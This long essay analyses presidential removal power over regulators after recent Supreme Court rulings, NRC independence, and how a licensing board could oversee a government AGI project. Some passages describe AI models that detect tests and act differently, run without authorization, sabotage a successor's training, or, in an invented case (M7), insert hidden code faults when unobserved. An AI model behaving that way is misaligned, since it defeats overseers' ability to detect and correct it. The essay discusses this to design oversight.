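Summaries of the decision differ on its basis. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) writes that the majority classed the Federal Reserve among bodies that do not exercise executive power. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrow ruling that the administration had not let Cook argue her case.

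The Supreme Court's opinion in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) supports Bomboy's account of the immediate reason for the ruling. Federal Reserve governors have fixed terms, and the President may remove them only "for cause", which under an old rule entitles them to notice of the charges and a chance to respond. Trump had given Cook neither. The Court also held that this protection against removal was constitutional. It saw the Federal Reserve as the successor to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress had kept out of presidential control because the founders feared political manipulation of money.

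DLA Piper's explanation is therefore misleading. The majority based the Federal Reserve's exception on history, not on a finding that the bank lacks executive power, and it upheld the bank's structure along with its "existing enforcement authorities". The government had not challenged the protection, and the Court discussed it in response to Justice Clarence Thomas, who thought it unconstitutional.

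The NRC has no founding-era precedent like the Federal Reserve's. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls the Federal Reserve the only exception so far to the *Slaughter* rule, and suggests that the Court may look for founding-era precedents in later cases. Congress probably could not protect reactor regulators from removal by moving reactor licensing into the Federal Reserve, because the Court declined in a footnote to suggest that Congress could give the Federal Reserve regulatory powers only loosely related to monetary policy.

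### Who should answer for a refusal

Roberts's main practical argument was that voters know whom to blame when something goes wrong if the President controls everyone who carries out the laws, but not if he shares that power with commissioners nobody can fire. He added that commissioners who are free of the President tend to depend more on Congress. The NRC's history gives this some support, since the agency changed its whole inspection system after Senator Domenici threatened its budget in 1998.

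The argument is especially strong for a defense program, because voters elect the President to defend the country. They cannot punish five unelected experts for stopping a weapon that turns out to have been safe and necessary.

Sotomayor replied that stability and impartial administration are also constitutional values, and that Congress and the President had long been free to balance them against accountability. She quoted Joseph Story, a nineteenth-century justice, who feared that an unlimited power to fire would make officials "mere tools and creatures of the president". She argued that presidents had plenty of influence without that power, since they chose the chairs of most commissions, shaped their budgets, and could still dismiss a member who neglected the job. More than a dozen presidents had accepted this arrangement.

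Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried that Congress might never have given commissions so much power if it had expected presidents to control them. Taking that power back could now require a two-thirds vote in both houses, because a President would probably veto the attempt. He also doubted that commissions had ever been as expert as their defenders claimed. Humphrey seems to have owed his seat mainly to party loyalty.

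Accountability to voters works best when they can see a decision and judge its results, so it works poorly for a secret program. Voters cannot blame a President for overruling a warning they never heard about, and an election after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. These limits weaken Roberts's argument as a guide to designing a safety body, but they do not help a commissioner keep her job, because the majority based its rule on the Constitution and would not let Congress make exceptions for good policy reasons.

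### Pressure before the ruling

The administration began treating the NRC as part of the President's staff more than a year before the Court ruled. In February 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which required most independent commissions to send important draft rules to the White House for review, as ordinary departments had done since 1981. The order also made the legal opinions of the President and the attorney general binding on the commissions' employees. The NRC lists the order among those that applied to its October 2026 rule on test reactors.

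White House review covers rules but not individual licenses, so it gives the President no formal say over a particular reactor. But a President who can shape the rules may be able to get the licensing decisions they want without that power.

On May 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which dealt only with the NRC. It told the commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months, and applications to keep existing ones running within a year. The commission also had to rewrite its regulations, reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation cause some harm, and cut staff. Each of these changes has respectable supporters, including longtime critics of slow reviews. But Congress had given such decisions to the commission in 1974, and now the President was setting its timetable and suggesting what some of them should be.

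The NRC took almost 22 months to deny Oklo's application. Under an 18-month deadline, it could have refused sooner, but it could also have felt pressure to approve the application with questions unanswered, especially if its leaders thought a refusal would anger the White House.

Three weeks later, on June 13, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whom President Biden had made chairman. Hanson's term ran until 2029. The message dismissing him gave no cause, and Hanson said the dismissal was contrary to existing law. A White House spokeswoman said organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Hanson had a strong argument because *Humphrey's Executor* was still the law, but a year later he would probably have had none. In January 2026 Trump also replaced the NRC's chair, which the President had always had the power to do.

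The commissioners rely on career staff, whose protection against being fired is also weakening. Gorsuch cited a 2026 rule that makes it easier to fire people from tens of thousands of federal jobs involving making policy or advising on it, including jobs at independent agencies. The rule probably doesn't cover most of the engineers who check calculations, but it could cover the managers who decide what to do with the results.

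### Test reactors without an NRC license

Executive Order 14301, also signed on May 23, 2025, created the program under which DOE authorizes private test reactors. Each company signs an agreement with DOE and pays its own costs. DOE reviews the company's safety analysis, checks that the equipment and operators are ready, and approves the start. It does not have to hold the public hearing that the NRC holds before granting a construction permit. The officials who approve the reactor work for the energy secretary, who also had to meet the President's July 2026 deadline.

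Whether the reactors need an NRC license depends on how DOE classifies them. The 1974 act requires a license for a DOE demonstration reactor if it supplies a utility's grid, or if its purpose is to demonstrate "the suitability for commercial application of such a reactor". The order treats the new reactors as research projects under DOE's control, which need no license. This distinction is weak because the companies hope to sell the designs. If a company later uses the results to support a commercial application, an opponent could argue that the test was a commercial demonstration from the start.

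There is a good safety argument for building test reactors, because a few months of operation may reveal faults that years of paperwork would not. Harvey Brooks complained in 1956 that Fermi 1 had no prototype, and these reactors are prototypes. The objection is that a President who wants reactors quickly can now have some of them approved by a department he fully controls, without firing anyone at the NRC.

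Executive Order 14299, signed the same day, similarly directed the Army to have a reactor running at a domestic base by the end of September 2028, with the Army as regulator.

### Pressure after the ruling, and the chair's defense

Executive Order 14300 had also directed the NRC to reduce the ACRS to the minimum the law allowed. The order could go no further because Congress had made the committee's reviews compulsory in 1957, after the dispute over Fermi 1. The President had been able to fire a commissioner by email, but he needed Congress to free the NRC from this legal duty. Within weeks of *Slaughter*, House members were debating a bill to limit the committee's reviews of new reactors, and Democrats were objecting to it (Patteson, 2026, *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors*).

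On October 22 the NRC finished its rule on using results from DOE and military test reactors. It was the first major change to the NRC's reactor rules since Trump ordered faster reviews. That order drew criticism that he was reducing the agency's independence, according to Reuters' *US nuclear power regulator allows applicants to include data from agency projects* (2026).

The order directed the NRC not to revisit risks that DOE or the military had already dealt with. The final rule is more cautious, and the NRC will still judge each commercial project for itself. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that, in response to 136 comments on its April draft, the NRC made clear that applicants remain responsible for meeting every legal requirement.

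Ho Nieh, the current chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defended the agency's independence at a conference in June 2026. *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026), which takes its title from his remarks, reports that he agreed with the administration about licensing reactors faster but maintained that the NRC was not compromising its safety mission. He argued that the agency should not cut itself off from the country's needs, including rapidly growing demand for electricity.

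Nieh's position is reasonable, since a regulator can work faster without becoming careless. But he agrees with the President, so we can learn little from his defense about what would happen if they disagreed. He made that defense less than three weeks before the Court ruled, and a chair who refused to approve an important reactor now would have much less legal protection than one who refused in 2024.

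### What a President cannot remove by firing people

Presidents can now dismiss regulators, but they must still obey the laws that regulators apply. Roberts wrote that the President is "not all powerful" and cited the steel seizure case of 1952. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court ruled six to three that no law gave him that power, and he returned the mills. So a safety body may still be able to stop a President if its power comes from a law that the President cannot satisfy just by replacing its members.

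The most useful law of this kind bans a reactor until a commission finds in writing that it is safe, much as a licensing rule does. If the President fires the commissioners, the reactor stays illegal until he finds replacements who will approve it and the Senate confirms them.

When an official has refused an order, Presidents have sometimes quickly found another who would carry it out. In October 1973 Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire Archibald Cox, the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned rather than do it, and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line, Robert Bork, fired Cox the same evening. The public outcry that followed helped to end Nixon's presidency.

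A commission would be harder to replace in one evening, because the general law on temporary appointments does not let a President put acting members on most independent commissions. Congress could strengthen the commission further by requiring more votes than one party can hold. The Congressional Research Service suggests supermajority voting and quorum rules as possible responses to *Slaughter*.

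The law would have to require four votes out of five seats, rather than four-fifths of the members in office. Otherwise, a President could fire the two members from the other party and let the remaining three approve the reactor unanimously. The law would also have to stop the commission from delegating the finding to its staff. A four-vote rule would let two stubborn members block a good reactor, and the Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may keep an agency from acting quickly or at all.

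Congress can also forbid spending. The Constitution lets the government spend only money that Congress has appropriated, and a federal official who knowingly spends more can go to prison. A law could bar spending on a test until the safety body has approved it. Congress can attach such a ban to a budget that the President needs, which makes it harder to veto than an ordinary bill. But bans in annual budgets expire unless Congress renews them, and administrations look for money elsewhere. In 2019 the first Trump administration moved $2.5 billion of military funds to a border wall that Congress had refused to fund in full, and the Supreme Court let the work go ahead while the lawsuits continued.

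Courts can enforce both kinds of ban, and the President cannot fire federal judges. In the Yucca Mountain case, a court ordered the NRC to resume a review that it and the administration had abandoned. But someone with a concrete injury has to sue, which is difficult if the program is secret. In 1981 the Supreme Court considered a complaint that the Navy had not studied the environmental risks of storing nuclear weapons in Hawaii. The Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to store any there. The justices unanimously rejected the complaint and concluded that whether the Navy had obeyed the law was "beyond judicial scrutiny".

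A duty to publish reasons is weaker, because it only makes a bad decision embarrassing. It helps most when it applies to the safety finding, since a court can then compare the finding with the evidence. A duty to explain a dismissal has a poor record. Congress requires presidents to give it 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct inside a department. In January 2025, Trump fired about 17 of them without doing so. That September, a federal judge ruled the firings unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors, because the President could give the notice and fire them again.

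State officials are safer from dismissal than federal regulators, as New Mexico and Idaho have shown. California also requires a written finding. Its 1976 law forbids new nuclear plants until a state commission finds that the federal government has approved a proven way to dispose of their waste. Only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, but the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because California had justified it on economic grounds. The law has blocked new plants for decades, although it applies to utilities and could not stop a DOE-owned reactor. States have power over federal projects only where Congress grants it, and Congress can withdraw it.

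In a national emergency, a President may also use or claim special powers that override some of these protections.

### Why Congress cannot hold the veto itself

If a President can fire any regulator with binding power, Congress might prefer to keep the decision for itself. Two Supreme Court rulings from the 1980s block the simplest ways to do this.

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and sending it to the President. An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a former student from Kenya, to stay in the country. The law let either house of Congress cancel such decisions, and the House of Representatives canceled this one by its own resolution. Congress had written nearly 300 of these "legislative vetoes" into law over fifty years, and the ruling made them unenforceable. A law that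 let a Senate committee halt a government reactor would fail for the same reason.

In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not give the power to carry out laws to an official it can remove. A budget law had let the head of GAO decide on spending cuts that the President then had to order. The Court struck down this arrangement because Congress can start the process of removing the head of GAO. GAO can therefore investigate a nuclear program and publish its findings, but Congress could not give it the power to license the program.

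Roberts used *Chadha* in *Slaughter* to argue that a long-standing practice can still be unconstitutional. Sotomayor objected that the legislative veto in *Chadha* had broken explicit rules about how bills become law, whereas the Constitution has no clause on firing officials. Her point about the text was fair, but she was in the minority. Together the three decisions mean that a federal safety body with binding power must belong to the executive branch, and that the President can almost certainly fire its leaders.

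Congress could still authorize a dangerous project for only one year at a time and make it illegal to continue without a new law. Either house could then stop the project by refusing to pass that law. *Chadha* would not prohibit this, because a law can expire without another vote. This comes closer than any commission to a veto that the President cannot remove, but few members of Congress would have the technical knowledge to use it well. They might also renew the project out of habit. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than sixty years, and a project inside that large bill might get little debate.

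## Applying the models to a state AGI project

Congress could require an AGI project to seek a new law every year, but the people running it would make dangerous decisions much more often. Hastings-Woodhouse has made the fullest proposal for a body that could judge each of those decisions. She takes no position on whether the government itself should build AGI, and asks only how it could do so more safely. She proposes an expert board with binding power like the NRC's, whose members the President and Senate would choose as they choose the DNFSB's.

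### A board with four checkpoints

The board would consist of technical experts under civilian leadership, even though the project would have military uses. An act of Congress would let it approve or forbid two main kinds of decision: training a large model with more computing power than before, and using a finished model for particular kinds of research inside the project. The board could also demand regular reports, and it would have the same access as on-site contractors to data centers, documents and staff. As far as possible, it would judge only technical safety. Other officials would decide what to do with the AI and how to handle a rival country during a pause.

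Each model would need the board's permission at four points. The last column of the table gives a rough equivalent for a reactor.

| Checkpoint | What the project wants to do next | Rough nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Start the long first stage of training, in which the model learns from a huge amount of data | Construction permit |
| After pretraining | Start post-training, which adjusts the model's skills and behavior | Low-power license |
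| Before internal deployment | Put the model to work inside the project, for example on AI research | Full operating license |
| Before each expansion of permissions | Give the model access to more systems, data or computing power | License amendment |

At each checkpoint, the project's engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for the next step. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved, probably four votes on a board of five. If they could not make the case, either because the model was unsafe or because nobody yet knew how to show it was safe, the project would stay at that checkpoint. The burden of proof would fall on the project, as it did on Oklo. A simple majority would be enough for smaller decisions that the board could reverse, such as approving a new test.

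A danger could also appear between checkpoints in a training run. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants even junior technical staff to be able to halt a run, through a designated colleague who has no contact with the model and so cannot be manipulated by it. Staff might have to justify the halt within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people and finally from the board. She admits that a saboteur could abuse this power, and suggests a weaker version in which staff may only request a pause. The President could also order a halt, but the board would have the final say on restarting a run that staff had stopped.

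She published the proposal nine months before *Slaughter* made it easy for a President to fire regulators, and before the DNFSB shrank to one member. A board that copied the DNFSB's appointment rules would now need other protection.

### How close the government is to such a project

The U.S. government has not announced an AGI project, and private companies still train the leading American models. The closest federal program is probably DOE's Genesis Mission. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to combine the department's supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories into a platform for AI-assisted research. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the stated aim is to speed up science rather than to build AGI.

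A President might be able to start an AGI project quickly. The Defense Production Act lets the government make companies accept contracts that national defense requires. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a literal reading of the Act might even let the government take over most of the computing power that leading models need, although whether this would work without Congress is disputed. But a safety board with binding powers needs a new law, so the project could be running before anyone had the power to veto any part of it.

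Most of the recent proposals for overseeing AI concern private companies. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would bar companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a DOE testing program. It would also have DOE draw up options for overseeing superintelligence, including nationalization. If DOE ran a nationalized project, it would be testing its own models, much as the AEC judged reactors it sponsored.

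In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine a licensing system for AI companies, with the NRC as one of their models. They conclude that Congress would have to create it, because courts no longer let agencies find such large powers in old laws. They also expect companies to sue over free speech and due process. A board that regulated only a government project would avoid most of those lawsuits, because a federal project has no free speech or due process rights against the government.

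The White House has also obtained a voluntary pledge through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

### Where AI differs from reactors

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, and changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that much of the comparison's value does not depend on similarity, because it is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good defense of studying nuclear history, but a copied licensing law would work only if AI resembles reactors in the respects that make licensing effective. Four differences between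 them could matter a lot.

*Nobody agrees on how to measure the risk.* Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the NRC expects a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Engineers can estimate this from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, but AI researchers have no comparable numbers. They also cannot fully trust their tests, because some models can detect a test and may behave differently during it. But before engineers could make such calculations, the AEC licensed reactors for years by asking experts to imagine the worst plausible accident. An AI board could do the same, and could refuse permission just because the evidence was too weak.

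The lack of a standard creates a different problem for the board. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that the project may be able to train a very advanced model before anyone can make a watertight safety case for it, and concludes that pauses are probably necessary. If the board strictly required a watertight case, as she proposes, it might refuse everything for years, and a President or Congress that wanted AGI would probably abolish it. Its best chance of surviving may be to approve narrow uses, which her proposal allows. For example, it could let a model check mathematical proofs on an isolated computer but not write code for its successor.

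*The danger may arise before any release.* A reactor's main hazard begins after its owner loads the fuel, and the AEC required a second permission before loading. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI testing organization Apollo Research, warns that some of the worst risks may arise while a developer is using a model internally. A model that does not follow its developers' intentions might start running without authorization inside the company or sabotage the training of its successor. A test just before release would come too late to prevent either.

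Licensing can deal with this problem if the law requires permission for each stage of the work, as reactor law does, rather than only before a product goes on sale. Catching violations would be harder. Inspectors can easily see whether a reactor is running, but an engineer could give a model new permissions in a few minutes and leave only a log entry. The board would need its own staff to read the logs.

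*Experts are scarce, and many work for developers.* Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. A government project might hire many of the experts who had heard of them. In 1954, Congress left regulation inside the AEC mainly because nuclear experts were similarly scarce, and the regulators then had to rely on the reactor developers for evidence.

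Hastings-Woodhouse would recruit from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Pentagon's weapons testers, and independent groups such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. These groups are small, so the board would probably still be short of staff. Congress could help by giving the board a research office, as it gave the NRC in 1974, and its own computing power. Reviewers could also use AI, but if they used the project's newest model, they would be relying on the system they were supposed to judge.

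*Rivals may not wait.* A President could object that pausing AGI would help an adversary. Hastings-Woodhouse answers that an AI nobody can control would be dangerous whichever country built it. This is a good answer if the main danger is loss of control, but a much weaker one if the President mainly fears what a rival government would do with an AI it could control.

Hatz summarizes work by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that rivals would stay close behind even a very secret AI project. A project with a short lead would have little time for safety research, but racing ahead would also help the rival if secrets leaked. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a DOE laboratory develop ways to check whether countries are obeying an agreement to slow down. Such checks would give a President an alternative to racing. A board of technical experts could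 not make that choice for the President, and its findings about a model's safety would not show how close a rival was.

### Five doublings during one review

The President's 2025 order gives the NRC up to 18 months to decide on a new reactor. The reactor's design hardly changes in that time, but AI can change a great deal. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model should complete with a given reliability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the horizon for 50 percent reliability on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months.

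After a review of *t* months, the newest models could therefore handle tasks 2^(*t*/3.6) times as long as when the review began. For an 18-month review, the factor is 2^5, or 32. The best public models had reached about 27 hours on METR's harder tasks, and 32 times that is 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

| Length of review | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.3 | 1.2 times |
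| 90 days | 0.8 | 1.8 times |
| 285 days (the DNFSB's longest path to a plan) | 2.6 | 6 times |
| 18 months (the NRC's deadline for a new reactor) | 5 | 32 times |
| 22 months (the NRC's review of Oklo) | 6.1 | 69 times |

These figures do not mean that a model becomes 32 times more capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold increase.

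The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried several ways of allowing for uncertainty about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent error in either direction would put the growth over 18 months between about 23 and 47 times.

It is less clear whether the trend applies to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than in Google's, and the gap was growing. But even if the horizon in real work doubled half as fast, every 7.2 months, it would grow almost sixfold during an 18-month review.

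Progress may also be speeding up. In a November 2026 stock market filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy, at which AI has helped to double the rate of progress from its earlier sustained best. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). If so, a forecast with a constant doubling time may be too low.

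The effect of the delay depends on the board's powers. If the project needs a license for each new model, it has to wait for the board, so the board's decision still applies to the project's latest model. But rivals do not have to wait, so every month of review increases the pressure to overrule the board. If the board can only advise, the project can continue during the review, and the advice may arrive after the model is no longer in use.

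Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Congress could give the board a deadline of, say, 30 days, and have a model count as rejected if the board hasn't decided by then. Approving models by default would be dangerous, because the President could then get them approved by leaving the board short of staff.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Nobody could properly review a new model in 30 days without already knowing a lot about it. The board would need staff with security clearances working in the project every day, like the NRC's resident inspectors. Two AI companies began letting outsiders work inside them in the fall of 2026, which gives some idea of what this arrangement might look like.

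In October Anthropic gave a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors or competitors, so it wanted independent experts to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six people got company equipment and desks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

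Anthropic used that right in the next report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing, but outsiders cannot fully check its reasoning.

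OpenAI has been more restrictive. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for signs that models try to subvert attempts to control them. Apollo Research may also publicly explain what limits it worked under.

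Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that gives Transluce staff six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. The staff can read the models' raw reasoning and OpenAI's safety case documents. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides whether they can see anything more. It can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will say publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused.

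NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the program appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the program falls short but welcomes it because nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

These agreements show that outsiders can work inside a secretive AI developer without making its work impossible. But none of the evaluators can stop a model, and they have access because the companies agreed to it. Even the DNFSB, which has a legal right of access, has had trouble using it, so a contract that a company may decline to renew is a weak basis for a regulator.

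If a state project adopted Transluce's publication limit, its evaluators might be able to publish almost nothing, because nearly every model might be internal-only. An advisory board gets most of its influence from the threat of embarrassment, which would then largely disappear. Congress could require unredacted reports to a few of its committees, much as OpenAI's safety committee gets Transluce's. But those committees would need staff who understood the reports, and could not easily tell voters what they had read.

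Security clearances are another weakness, because a President could try to keep a stubborn reviewer out of the building by revoking their clearance, without firing them. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a civil service board could not second-guess the Navy's refusal to clear a worker, because such judgments generally belong to the executive branch. The Court left room for Congress to provide otherwise, so a law creating the review board could protect its members' access. Whether courts would enforce that protection against a President is uncertain.

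### A refusal, day by day

In this invented case, a federal project has trained a model called M7 and wants to use it to design and run the experiments that will produce its successor, M8. In two tests, M7 inserted a fault into code when nothing suggested that anyone would check it. The engineers retrained the model and the faults stopped, but the engineers cannot show whether the training removed the tendency or just made it harder to detect.

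On day 0, a five-member safety board votes four to one against letting the project use M7. The President has an intelligence report that a Chinese project is three months behind, and he wants M7 working immediately. The engineers could turn it on in an afternoon.

If the board can only advise, M7 starts work on day 1. The board can send a formal recommendation, but under a timetable like the DNFSB's, the head of the project might not have to accept or reject it until day 75, or day 120 with an extension. If the board calls the danger imminent, the decision goes to the President, who has already made up his mind. The recommendation contains secrets, so the board cannot publish it.

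The advice may still do some good. The engineers might read the board's reasons and decide to monitor M7 more closely, and the head of the project might limit what M7 can do for fear of being blamed later. By day 90, though, M7 has been writing code for M8 for three months. Turning M7 off would not remove any faults it had put in M8, whereas shutting down an unlicensed reactor would prevent most kinds of further damage.

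Now suppose the project has, instead of a board, an internal director with powers like those of the head of Naval Reactors. She refuses to certify M7 on day 0, and the engineers leave it off. She knows the system well, so by day 2 she can offer a compromise in which M7 works on an isolated computer and a person reads every line of its code. An outside board might need weeks to work this out. If the President accepts, the project gets some of the benefit with much less risk, which is probably the best outcome in any version of this case.

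If he does not accept, the two secretaries she reports to can end her term on day 10 without giving a reason. Her successor would need technical experience, which her deputy probably has, so the deputy could take over and sign the certificate by day 20. M7 would then work unsupervised for the remaining 70 days. A director with many friends in Congress, as Rickover had, might keep the job longer. But a director who is also responsible for delivering M8 on time might never have refused.

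The President has a harder time with a licensing commission, even if he can fire its members at will. It is illegal to use M7 without a license, so the model stays off after the vote. On day 3 he fires one of the four members who voted no. The other three now know he could fire them too. If two of them change their votes, the license passes three to one, which could happen within a week or two.

If they hold firm, the President needs two new commissioners to join the one who already agrees with him. He can create the vacancies by firing people, but the Senate still has to confirm the replacements. Recent nominees to the DNFSB waited more than a year, though senators who shared his fear of China could move much faster. M7 might be running lawfully by day 60 or still be off on day 90. In this scenario, the Senate effectively decides whether M7 runs, perhaps without knowing much about it.

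Finally, suppose Congress has forbidden anyone to use a model like M7, or to spend money on using it, without a certificate approved by at least four of the board's five members. The President has one member's vote and needs three more. If two of the members who voted no give in to his threats, he needs one new member, and if all four resist, he needs three. He is unlikely to get a certificate by day 90 unless members give in or the Senate hurries. He could also ask Congress to change the law, which it could do quickly if it believed the intelligence report.

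The President might instead look for a way around the law. His lawyers could call the work "testing" rather than "use", or advise him in secret that Congress cannot restrict the commander in chief in this way. Officials who approved the spending would risk prison, and the company that runs the data center would probably want to see the legal advice. The board's resident staff, if they still had access, would see M7 running and could tell the congressional committees that day. A lawsuit might take longer than 90 days, and it might fail because nobody could show that a secret program had injured them personally.

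Something similar happened after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when President George W. Bush authorized surveillance without the court orders that a 1978 law required. A secret legal opinion supported him, and the Justice Department regularly certified the program. In March 2004 the acting attorney general, James Comey, refused to sign. Bush renewed the program with the White House counsel's signature instead. Comey and other officials, including the director of the FBI, then prepared to resign, and within days Bush agreed to change parts of the program.

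The 1978 law had not stopped the secret program in more than two years, but the threats to resign changed it quickly, probably because Bush could not have hidden so many departures. On day 90 of the invented case, M7 may likewise be off only because enough officials and engineers have refused to turn it on without a certificate.
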